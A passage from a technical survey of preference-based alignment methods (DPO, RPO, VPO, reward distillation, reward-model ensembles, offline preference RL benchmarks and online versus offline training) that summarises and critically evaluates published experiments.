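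Liu and colleagues tested RPO by retraining two public chat models, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters. They kept DPO's settings, added the supervised term, and chose $\eta=0.005$ by performance on a test split.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-beta | Reference | 7.2% | 5.09 |
| Zephyr-beta | Released DPO model | 13.2% | 7.20 |
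| Zephyr-beta | DPO, retrained | 21.2% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr-beta | RPO | 23.3% | 7.38 |
| Zephyr-gemma | Reference | 8.4% | 7.27 |
| Zephyr-gemma | Released DPO model | 14.8% | 7.72 |
| Zephyr-gemma | DPO, retrained | 15.4% | 7.69 |
| Zephyr-gemma | RPO | 15.5% | 7.92 |

On Zephyr-beta, the supervised term added 2 points on AlpacaEval 2, while the two DPO models differed by 8 points. Ordinary training choices evidently mattered more than this regulariser. When GPT-4 compared responses to held-out prompts, RPO beat DPO with win rates of 56% and 54%. Each win rate is based on 150 judgements, so its standard error is up to 4 points.

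RPO also gave the preferred responses a higher probability throughout training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of less overoptimisation, but the supervised term directly trains the model to raise this probability, so it would rise whether or not the responses improved.

RPO takes almost no more computation than DPO. When the preferred responses serve as the baseline, DPO already computes every log-probability that RPO's added term needs. RPO requires no reward model or sampling, and developers can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities in advance.

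### Biasing the reward estimate by its own value

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reach the same loss without starting from an adversary. They observe that a reward function which overrates some response also promises a high value to whoever optimises it. Their method, VPO, therefore fits the reward model by minimising

$$\mathcal L(r)+\alpha\,J^*(r),\qquad J^*(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi),$$

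where $J(r,\pi)$ is the KL-regularised objective under the reward $r$. Among reward functions that explain the labels about equally well, this favours the one that promises least.

Because the labels do not fix the zero point of the reward, $J^*$ could be lowered indefinitely by subtracting a constant. Mei and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward of a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to be zero. Under that condition, the formula for the reward in terms of its optimal policy gives

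$$J^*(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Substituting this into the objective gives RPO's loss, with the calibration policy as the baseline. Mei and colleagues also reverse the sign of the bias for online learning, where optimism makes the policy more likely to sample uncertain responses.

VPO's policy maximises a worst case over a confidence set of rewards, those whose fit is within some slack of the best. For a fixed weight, the slack depends on the policy being evaluated. In the three-response example with $\alpha=1$ and no KL penalty, the slack is 0.02 for the policy that always answers A and 2.1 for the policy that always answers C. A fixed weight can therefore still penalise poorly covered policies more heavily.

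Their theorem covers linear rewards and sets $\alpha=\sqrt n$. With 101 comparisons, $\alpha$ is about 10, which corresponds to $\omega\approx0.1$, close to the value that reproduced FREEHAND's policy. In the same example, the theorem of Liu and colleagues gives $\alpha\approx0.35$ and $\beta\approx0.1$ if the logarithmic term is again 10. The resulting policy answers C 66% of the time. This is consistent with their theorem, whose bound on the loss exceeds 80 although no policy can lose more than 3, but it shows that the constants in a valid proof can be useless as settings.

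The VPO bound has a weakness that other pessimistic proofs avoid. It depends on the learned policy through a term $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$, which measures how well the comparisons cover the gap between that policy and the calibration policy. Mei and colleagues bound $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ using the least-tested direction in feature space, so the worst-case guarantee becomes vacuous if the comparisons never test some feature.

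### Tests of the value bias

Mei and colleagues first tested offline VPO on synthetic problems, including a choice among ten actions with random rewards. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO lost less reward than a maximum-likelihood learner at every dataset size they tested. VPO used the reference policy as its calibration policy, so it had no privileged information about which actions were good.

The language-model experiments used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each preference pair matched the correct answer with one of three wrong ones. The experiments compared VPO with DPO and with IPO (identity preference optimisation), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, on Flan-T5-XL and on Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. DPO's accuracy fell substantially after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's stayed steady up to 3,000.

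The calibration policy in this test was the distribution of correct answers, so VPO's extra term amounted to supervised training on those answers. Pessimism may have helped, but showing this would require a comparison with supervised training alone.

The optimistic version of VPO gained little over iterative DPO on open-ended chat. After one round of online training, VPO had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 22.5%, compared with 20.5% for iterative DPO. After three rounds, both had a win rate of 22.2%.

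### Distilling reward models into the policy

RPO and VPO don't use an explicit reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) argues for using one, because DPO's loss sets no finite target for the reward gap between winning and losing responses. If every response appears in only one comparison and the policy is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when every losing response has probability zero and every winning response has some positive probability, however small. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches this state, but not the state itself.

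DPO can shift probability to sequences outside the preference data. For example, suppose a policy chooses each word independently, and "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog sat". DPO raises the weight of "cat" and lowers that of "dog", because the two sequences differ only in that word. The sequence "cat cat cat" then becomes more likely relative to "the cat sat", because it contains the favoured word three times.

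Distillation avoids this by fitting an ordinary reward model $\hat r$ to the labels and then training the policy to reproduce its score differences:

$$\Big(\big[\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward, as in DPO. The pairs need no labels, so developers can use as many as they like. If the pairs cover every possible response, the minimiser is the policy that exact RLHF would find for $\hat r$, so distillation also reproduces the effects of the reward model's mistakes. With the capped maximum-likelihood reward of the three-response example and $\beta=1$, the distilled policy answers C 53% of the time, as RLHF does.

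To add pessimism, Fisch and colleagues use a family of $k$ reward models and maximise the policy's worst-case advantage over the reference policy across the models, minus the KL penalty. They convert this into choosing, from the $k$ policies that are each optimal for one model, the one with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. In practice, they train on the distillation loss for whichever reward model the policy currently matches best, plus $\gamma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$.

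The conversion requires the family of reward models to contain averages of its members, which a short list does not. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, one model scores them 1 and −1, and the other scores them −1 and 1. The original objective would select the reference policy, which is safe because its advantage is zero under both models. The search would instead select one of the two candidate policies. With $\beta=1$, each candidate gives one response 88% probability, and its average reward under the other model is −0.76.

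The added KL term is an expectation over the reference policy's responses, so it equals the supervised loss on those responses up to a constant. Adding it to DPO, without any reward model, gives RPO with the reference policy as the baseline. Three separate derivations therefore lead to the same regulariser.

### A test with a known bias

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on TL;DR summaries. They trained an "oracle" reward model, relabelled the comparisons with it, and later used it to score the results. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, compared with a natural rate of 61%, creating a false link between length and quality.

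To build the family of reward models for pessimistic distillation, researchers in one study trained five models on data subsets with different length biases. They report that distillation, especially its pessimistic form, did much better than DPO and IPO when the training data were biased. On unbiased data, the methods performed similarly.

The design favours the family approach because the family's members differed in how they treated length, the property that the experimenters had distorted, so at least one was likely to treat it roughly correctly. A developer who does not know which bias the data contain cannot build such a family on purpose. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that a family that is too small may contain no good model, while one that is too large penalises every departure from the reference policy.

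The five reward models add computation mainly before policy training. Each needs its own training run but scores the fixed pairs only once, and none has to be in memory while the policy trains.

### Ensembles as a rough confidence set

The most direct substitute for a confidence set is a handful of reward models trained on the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. A separate "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward.

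The experiments optimised responses with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither the minimum nor the disagreement penalty showed any overoptimisation, but the mean did when 25% of the labels were wrong. Under PPO, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Both did at least as well as a single reward model at every strength of the KL penalty.

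The gains are more consistent than those of RPO over DPO, but they have less theoretical support. An ensemble contains only the reward models that a few training runs produced, which may not include the least favourable reward function that fits the labels. In the three-response example, models that differ only in their random initialisation would all be trained on C's lucky win and would all tend to overrate C. If each model were trained on its own random resample of the data, about 37% of resamples would omit that label, and the chance that at least one of five models was trained without it would be 90%. That model might still overrate C, since it would have no evidence either way.

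Taking the minimum for each response is also stricter than FREEHAND's rule, which takes the minimum of the whole policy's value. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. A policy that uses each response half the time has an average score of 0.5 under either model, but the response-by-response minimum gives it 0. The minimum is also sensitive to arbitrary offsets. If one model's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', its score is always the minimum and the other models have no effect. Developers therefore need to put the scores on a common scale, which is the purpose of the reference term in FREEHAND.

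Ensembles take a lot of compute when the policy generates new responses, because every member must score each one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute by giving one network three linear output layers, or heads. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and reward model, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, PPO reached similar gold rewards whether it used three heads or three full models. The shared network needed one epoch of training, while each full model needed three. But the heads share all their features, so their scores cannot differ because of anything the features leave out.

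Sampling can take more compute than the reward models do. In the 2023 experiments, it took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score the best-of-$n$ data, which consisted of 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

### Choosing the settings without the true reward

All these methods train by stochastic gradients, so what separates them in practice is memory, sampling and tuning.

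| Method | Networks in memory during policy training | Fresh responses | Settings beyond those of DPO or PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FREEHAND | Policy and reward model, both training | Every step | $\omega$, balance of the two learning rates |
| RPO and offline VPO | Policy | None | $\alpha$, choice of baseline |
| Pessimistic distillation | Policy | None, or a fixed set from the reference policy | $\gamma$, choice of reward models |
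| Ensemble with PPO | Policy, value network, reference policy and $k$ reward models | Every step | $k$, rule for combining scores |
| Multi-head ensemble with PPO | Same, with one reward network | Every step | Number of heads, rule for combining scores |

(For RPO, VPO and distillation, the table assumes that developers compute the reference policy's log-probabilities and any reward scores beforehand.)

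By these criteria, the supervised term is the easiest to adopt, but its weight must still be chosen. The $\alpha=\sqrt n$ rule corresponds to $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.004 for the roughly 60,000 comparisons used to train Zephyr-beta. Liu and colleagues chose 0.005 by trial. The agreement may be a coincidence, since they used the same value for Zephyr-gemma, whose dataset was about a ninth as large.

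Checking how well the policy's implicit reward predicts held-out labels is of limited use for tuning the weight $\alpha$, because those labels mostly compare responses that the data already cover well. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, RPO predicts that A beats B 73.1% of the time with $\alpha=1$ and 73.0% with $\alpha=10$. No realistic number of held-out comparisons between A and B could separate these predictions, even though C's probability is 20% in one policy and 6% in the other.

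A useful test has to judge the trained policy's own outputs. The experiments all did this, using GPT-4, an answer key, or an oracle or gold reward model. Mei and colleagues describe choosing $\alpha$ without prior information as an open problem. In the meantime, a developer can set aside a small labelling budget for comparing candidate policies. If one policy's true win rate against another is 56%, about 280 judgements without ties are needed for its lead over 50% to equal two standard errors.

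## Experiments on simulated control tasks

In a simulated control task, researchers know the true reward, so they can hide it from the learner, generate preference labels from it, and use it to score the final policy. These tasks also fit the general theory better than text generation does, because the learner does not know in advance which states its actions will lead to.

Most experiments use D4RL or Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button or closing a box. The best-known D4RL datasets contain recordings of three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) that learn to move forward. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" recordings were collected while that policy was being trained, and "medium-expert" recordings come half from a partly trained policy and half from an expert. Scores are usually scaled so that a random policy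 gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

### The usual procedure

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, set out the procedure that most studies follow.

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short segments and ask an annotator which of two segments is better.
2. Fit a reward network $\hat r$ to the answers by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the total reward of each segment.
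3. Use $\hat r$ to give every recorded step a reward, including steps that nobody compared.
4. Run a standard offline RL algorithm on the relabelled recordings.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) are common choices for step 4. They avoid actions that are missing from the recordings or assign them lower values, but they use the fitted reward as if it were correct, without FREEHAND's pessimism about the reward.

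### Constraining the actions

Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, restrict which actions the policy may take. They fit a reward as usual and train a second network, $\pi_b$, to imitate the recorded actions. The new policy can only add a small correction $a'$ to the imitated action:

$$a=\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal A}\big(\pi_b(s)+a'\big),\qquad |a'_j|\le r\ \text{ for every coordinate } j.$$

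The projection keeps the result within the robot's physical limits. An ordinary RL algorithm then finds the corrections that maximise the fitted reward. A smaller radius $r$ makes the method more conservative.

The box stands in for a more general rule that allows only actions with $\pi_b(a\mid s)\ge p$. If the actions are discrete, under this rule the policy can make an action at most $1/p$ times as likely as imitation does. Over 20 steps with $p=0.1$, a whole trajectory can still become $10^{20}$ times as likely. Xu and colleagues prove no guarantee. The box can also be in the wrong place. If half the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the imitation network may steer for the middle.

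Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine D4RL datasets, with a million pairs of 20-step segments for each. They sampled the labels with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The naive two-step method and its KL-regularised version both start from the imitation policy. The naive method maximises the fitted reward without restriction, and the KL-regularised version adds a penalty for moving away from that policy.

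| Method | Policy training uses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IQL with the true reward | Recordings | 81.2 |
| Constrained actions | Simulator | 74.4 |
| IQL with the fitted reward | Recordings | 65.3 |
| KL-regularised two-step | Simulator | 58.9 |
| Naive two-step | Simulator | 57.9 |
| Imitation only | Recordings | 48.8 |

Constrained actions beat the KL penalty on seven of the nine datasets, most clearly on Walker2d medium-replay (88 against 45). Both exceptions were Hopper datasets. The KL penalty raised the naive method's average by only one point.

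The three two-step methods are offline only in that their labels are fixed, since their policies train in the simulator. That training may account for some of the nine-point lead over IQL with the same fitted reward.

Xu and colleagues also tracked the fitted and true rewards during training. The two moved together in their examples of constrained training, but in opposite directions in several naive and KL-regularised runs, so the KL penalty did not reliably prevent overoptimisation. The plots are selected examples and do not show how often this happened.

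The scores in the table understate the problem because they are for the best policy each method reached at any point in training, and finding that policy requires the true reward. A developer who kept the policy with the highest fitted reward could do much worse.

### Good policies from uninformative rewards

Shin and colleagues tested whether these benchmarks need a reward by replacing every reward in 17 D4RL datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average reward. They then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher reward than expected. If every reward is zero, all the weights are equal and AWR becomes plain imitation.

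| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Maze, medium size | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

(These are raw returns, so they are comparable only within a row.)

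Only five of the 17 datasets met Shin and colleagues' threshold for a serious loss. Two of the five were mazes, where the recordings show a robot travelling to many destinations and only the reward identifies the right one. Shin and colleagues conclude that expert data need no reward, but their expert results are weak evidence for this. Even with the true reward, AWR did far worse on HalfCheetah's expert data than on its medium data, so it may have failed to learn from the expert recordings.

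This finding means that a preference method's score should be compared with the score from a constant reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training with the true reward scores 100, the best version of Shin and colleagues' method scored 94 on both Hopper medium and the smaller maze. A constant reward scores about 104 on Hopper and 13 on the maze, so only the maze result is evidence that the learner gained anything from the comparisons.

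### Why pessimistic learners tolerate wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that some policies do well even when trained on the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on D4RL and Meta-World, using zero, random and negated rewards.

Their explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that each step counts 1% less than the one before, and that staying upright earns 0.5 per step. When the rewards are negated, a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps collects −50, while one that falls after 100 steps collects only −32. An ordinary learner would therefore learn to fall. But the data contain no recordings of what follows a fall, and if a pessimistic learner assigns a reward of −1 to every later step, the total for falling drops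 to −68, so it learns to stay upright.

This only works if the training data do not show that a fall ends the episode, so Li and colleagues removed the end-of-episode transitions from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they trained with wrong rewards.

A sufficiently pessimistic learner provably approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, among policies that stay within the recorded states and actions. If all such policies are good, almost any reward will work. Hopper's medium recordings nearly meet this condition, because they end when the robot falls, so the longest ones are the best. HalfCheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, and training on them with wrong rewards mostly worked no better than imitation. The more varied medium-replay recordings of Hopper and Walker2d also required a better reward, because they contain many ways to stay upright without moving fast.

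Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. If $\hat J^*$ estimates the best possible return and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest return from the zero, random and negated rewards, they measure the bias of a dataset by

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-J_{\text{wrong}},\,0\}}.$$

If the best return is 100 and the worst control reaches 80, the bias is 5. Xu and colleagues did not run this control, so their results do not show how much of the gain over imitation depended on the preferences.

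Tasks that never appear in the recordings provide stronger evidence. Shin and colleagues had six participants teach a simulated robot to circle a maze anticlockwise. No recording contained a full circle, yet all six succeeded. In another test, the learner was given 200-step recordings of a cart with a pole moving at random. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 steps in these recordings, and for 111 after preference training.

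### Labels from people

Most of these experiments use scripted labels, which a program computes from the true reward. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao et al., 2024) instead collected labels from about 100 hired crowdworkers with no experience of RL or robotics. The workers received instructions and five annotated examples, and the researchers discarded labels from those who did poorly on a small set that experts had also labelled. In a check on one driving task, these steps brought agreement with the experts to 98%.

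The following averages are for IQL with a simple reward network on D4RL.

| Tasks | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion datasets | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Six maze datasets with a four-legged robot | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Nine datasets with a robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

On locomotion tasks, scores depended on the offline RL algorithm but hardly on the source of the labels. With the same crowd labels, CQL averaged 50 and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to a standard algorithm, averaged 52. On Hopper medium-replay, CQL scored 95 with the true reward and 2 with a reward fitted to either kind of label, so an algorithm that works well with true rewards can fail with fitted ones.

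Yuan and colleagues also collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games. Crowd labels gave a higher average score than scripted labels in all five, but in three games the difference was well within the variation between runs. The clearest gain was in Breakout, where the score was 34 with crowd labels, 3 with scripted labels and 80 with the true reward. In three driving scenarios, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with a hand-designed reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people judge a segment as a whole, while a script only adds up rewards. They report no runs with uninformative rewards.

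Human labels remain scarce. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses crowdsourced labels for locomotion and maze tasks, but *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them for only one dataset, Hopper medium-replay. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses 2,000 scripted comparisons in one setting and only 100 human comparisons for a pen-handling task.

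### Learning without a reward model

DPO avoids a reward model by expressing the reward through the policy. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) does something similar for control, using a Q-function, which gives the expected total reward after taking an action in a state. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and a state value $V$, the reward that a Q-function implies is

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')].$$

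The method puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and improves the policy at the same time. The implied reward changes whenever the policy does, which sometimes makes training unstable. Competing methods used networks with two to ten times as many parameters.

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, inverse preference learning averaged 60.6, while IQL with a fitted reward averaged 65.3. Inverse preference learning did much worse in a later test on Meta-World.

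### Testing an algorithm that has a guarantee

That test comes from Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, who turn FREEHAND's max-min problem into an algorithm called APPO. The adversary in APPO is a Q-function $f$, so the learner can evaluate the policy on recorded states without running it. At each round, APPO finds the $f$ that minimises

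$$\sum_h\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[f(s_h,\pi)-f(s_h,a_h)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big|\big[r_f(\tau^0)-r_f(\tau^1)\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big]\Big|,$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the policy's actions. The first term lowers the value of those actions relative to the recorded ones. The second keeps the implied reward gaps close to the fitted ones. The policy then shifts probability towards actions with high $f$.

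Kang and Oh prove that APPO finds a near-optimal policy if the data cover the best policy's whole trajectories. Avoiding a confidence set requires more data. The number of labelled pairs in their bound grows with the square of the trajectory ratio, while FREEHAND's grows at most in proportion to it. The number of unlabelled trajectories grows like $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the target loss $\epsilon$ can require 16 times as many.

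The tested version departs from the theorem by taking gradient steps instead of finding an exact minimum. It also replaces the expectation over next states with the one recorded next state, which is exact only if transitions are deterministic. The labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model either. A script marks the segment with the higher reward as preferred if the gap exceeds 12.5 and otherwise records a tie.

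A strength of Kang and Oh's experiments is that they use Meta-World datasets on which a learner trained with random or constant rewards fails. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, with 500 comparisons of 25-step segments.

| Task | IQL, true reward | IQL, fitted reward | Inverse preference learning | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 88 | 10 | 35 | 54 |
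| Same, with a wall | 56 | 0 | 9 | 64 |
| Turn dial | 75 | 61 | 32 | 81 |
| Close box | 93 | 29 | 6 | 18 |
| Sweep | 98 | 87 | 27 | 27 |
| Sweep into hole | 79 | 28 | 32 | 24 |
| Open drawer | 100 | 98 | 19 | 88 |
| Pull lever | 98 | 79 | 31 | 76 |
| Average | 86 | 49 | 24 | 54 |

APPO and IQL used the same fitted reward model, so their results differ because of how they train the policy. APPO's higher average depends on the two button tasks. On the other six, IQL leads by 64% to 52%. With 1,000 comparisons, the averages over all eight tasks were 56% for APPO and 51% for IQL. APPO also beat a version of IQL trained on the true reward on two tasks, but those two methods differ in policy learner as well as reward. The experiment shows that an algorithm derived from a proof can compete with the usual procedure, but not that its pessimism makes it reliably better.

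### What carries over to language models

The divergence between fitted and true reward applies most directly to language models, because they are also trained against a fitted reward with a KL penalty. How well the other findings from control tasks apply depends on three differences between the two settings.

Text differs from control tasks first in its transitions. A developer can sample and score new responses without a robot or a simulator, so text does not need the offline RL algorithm in step 4. Text also gives a learner fewer chances to recombine recorded data. In the maze, the robot learned to circle by joining the start of one recorded path to the end of another where the two crossed. In text, two different token sequences never reach the same state, because the state contains every earlier token.

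Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a guarantee for trajectory comparisons that needs only step-by-step coverage. This is consistent with the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues because Ren and Xie assume that the data were collected by a policy that depends only on the current state. If such a policy chose $a$ and $b$ equally often at two independent steps, a quarter of the recordings would contain $a$ at both steps. Guarantees like this for long horizons offer less for text, because the state before the last token includes the rest of the response, so covering that step means covering the whole response.

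Ren and Xie show that when a trajectory earns up to one point per step, learning from one noisy total score per trajectory takes on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories of length $H$. If the allowed loss $\epsilon$ is a fixed fraction of the maximum return, this number grows like $H^2$. Treating a language model's response as a single action avoids this growth in the number of trajectories, but not the coverage problem. Tasks with many turns are closer to control tasks. If a task succeeds only when all of its $H$ stages do, Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, or about a million for 20 stages.

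The reference policy differs too. In the control experiments, the imitation policy learns only from the recordings, so a policy that stays near it also stays near the data. This doesn't hold for a language model, which learns most of its abilities before preference training and can produce many good responses unlike any in the preference dataset. A strong reference model could also make a preference method look effective when the labels contribute little. Training on the same pairs with randomly swapped labels would test for this, much as the wrong-reward control does.

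## Experiments on fresh samples and separate reward models

Online training samples responses from the current policy, called on-policy data, and scores them with a reward model fitted to the recorded comparisons. Iterative training does the same in a few large rounds, and offline training uses only the recorded responses. Since 2024, controlled experiments have usually found that online and iterative training produce better language models than offline training, even when all three start from the same labels. Researchers still disagree about why.

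### Why fresh samples should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why this result is surprising. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on a dataset can add information about its source. The learner trains the reward model on the comparisons and then uses it to score new responses, so the scores add no information about the annotators' preferences beyond what the comparisons contain.

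They also prove that online and offline training can lead to the same policy. Suppose that the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent the same set of reward functions, and that every fit reaches its exact optimum. The policy class then contains a policy whose implicit reward is $r$, the reward function that best fits the labels. DPO finds that policy, which is also the KL-regularised optimum for $r$. With a reference policy, the proof also requires the class to contain the best of all possible policies. The result holds for any amount of data and any coverage.

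Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores in their proof that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF, which is why the proof seems to contradict this finding. If the three-response example leaves out the comparison involving C, DPO could give C a probability of 90%, while RLHF with rewards between 0 and 3 could give it at most 53%. RLHF could also give C 90% if the reward model could score C 5.1 above B.

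The inequality limits how much a perfect learner could extract from the labels, but gradient descent may extract much less. Many policies also fit a finite dataset equally well, and two training procedures can produce different ones.

### The size of the gap

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training on four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. They first trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on each dataset and relabelled the comparisons with it, so that they knew the true preference between any two responses. In offline training, they fitted a 770-million-parameter policy to the relabelled pairs. For online training, they fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs and used it to label responses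 that the policy generated at each step. Both methods used IPO's squared loss. They then used the golden model to compare each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy.

With both online and offline training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, most clearly for summarisation and helpfulness. The tuning favoured offline training, which was run with several learning rates and penalties for up to 20,000 steps, while online training was run with one setting for 4,000 steps. The gap narrowed only slowly as the policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

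Swamy and colleagues found a similar gap under tighter controls. They used the TL;DR summarisation data and Pythia, a family of small open models, and trained with DPO's loss both offline and online. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, with one linear layer added, and was trained on the same pairs. For online training, the policy generated 25 responses to each prompt, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. With the same number of gradient steps, online training beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the recorded pairs did.

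In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the failure that Song and colleagues analysed. In their example, DPO can minimise its loss while giving 90% probability to a response that the reference policy never produces, whereas PPO's KL penalty rules this out.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods by training the same base models on the same preference pairs, with at most 60,908 pairs from each dataset. The table gives PPO's average lead over DPO.

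| Capability | PPO minus DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +3.4 |

On comparisons from StackExchange, PPO improved on the supervised model and DPO did not. The study also varied the preference data, the reward model and the prompts separately. Better preference data helped most, followed by the choice of algorithm, a better reward model, and extra prompts. This ranking depends on the range of options the study compared. Replacing a poor dataset can help a lot, but a developer who already has good data may gain more from changing the algorithm.

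PPO differs from DPO in its loss and in its use of a reward model and fresh samples, so these comparisons measure the gain but cannot isolate its cause.

### Coverage, quality and the order of the data

One explanation for online training's advantage is that the policy generates a much wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair of responses from an online run and trained a new policy offline on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on the same labeled pairs in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on chat, where it came much closer to online training.

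Coverage alone therefore cannot explain the gap on the other tasks. Shuffling removes the match between each response and the policy that learns from it. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the match need not be exact, but heavier shuffling made the result much worse.

The loss also mattered. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winner of each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Unlike supervised training, contrastive losses such as IPO and DPO directly lower the probability of some responses. This is of little use when the policy would hardly ever produce those responses, and it may shift probability to responses that nobody has judged.

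Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that on-policy sampling and these negative updates both make training mode-seeking, meaning that the policy concentrates on some of the best responses even if it misses others. Supervised training instead spreads probability over all the good responses in the data. They also found that online training has no clear advantage on tasks where the learned reward is highest for responses like those in the dataset.

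A second explanation is that offline datasets contain mediocre responses. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs from their best online policies and labelled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model, even though the policies that generated them had high win rates. A comparison between two excellent answers contains no direct information about whether either is better than an ordinary one, so training on it may not move the model towards them.

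Pairs in which at least one response came from the starting model worked much better, whether the other response came from the same model or from an online policy after 800 steps. A large difference in quality between the two responses did not help if both were unlike the starting model's output. For a developer who can train only once on a fixed dataset, these results favour responses close to what the model already writes.

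In a related experiment, Swamy and colleagues built a dataset only from the supervised model's own responses, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. One round of online training from the supervised model did no better than offline DPO, so the usual advantage of online training disappeared. A round that started from the offline DPO policy still helped. The responses in the original TL;DR data came from many different models, so part of the earlier gap may be due to how much those responses differed from the policy's own.

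### Explicit and implicit reward models

Online training also uses a separate reward model, which may score responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, a sum of log-probability changes over all tokens.

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, explicit preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at about 70%. The preference models had an advantage because they read both responses together. They were also more accurate on new responses from online training, though their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data.

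Among offline runs, a policy's accuracy at classifying the recorded preference pairs had little relation to its win rate. Online policies won more often than offline ones, even though their accuracy on those pairs was at or below chance.

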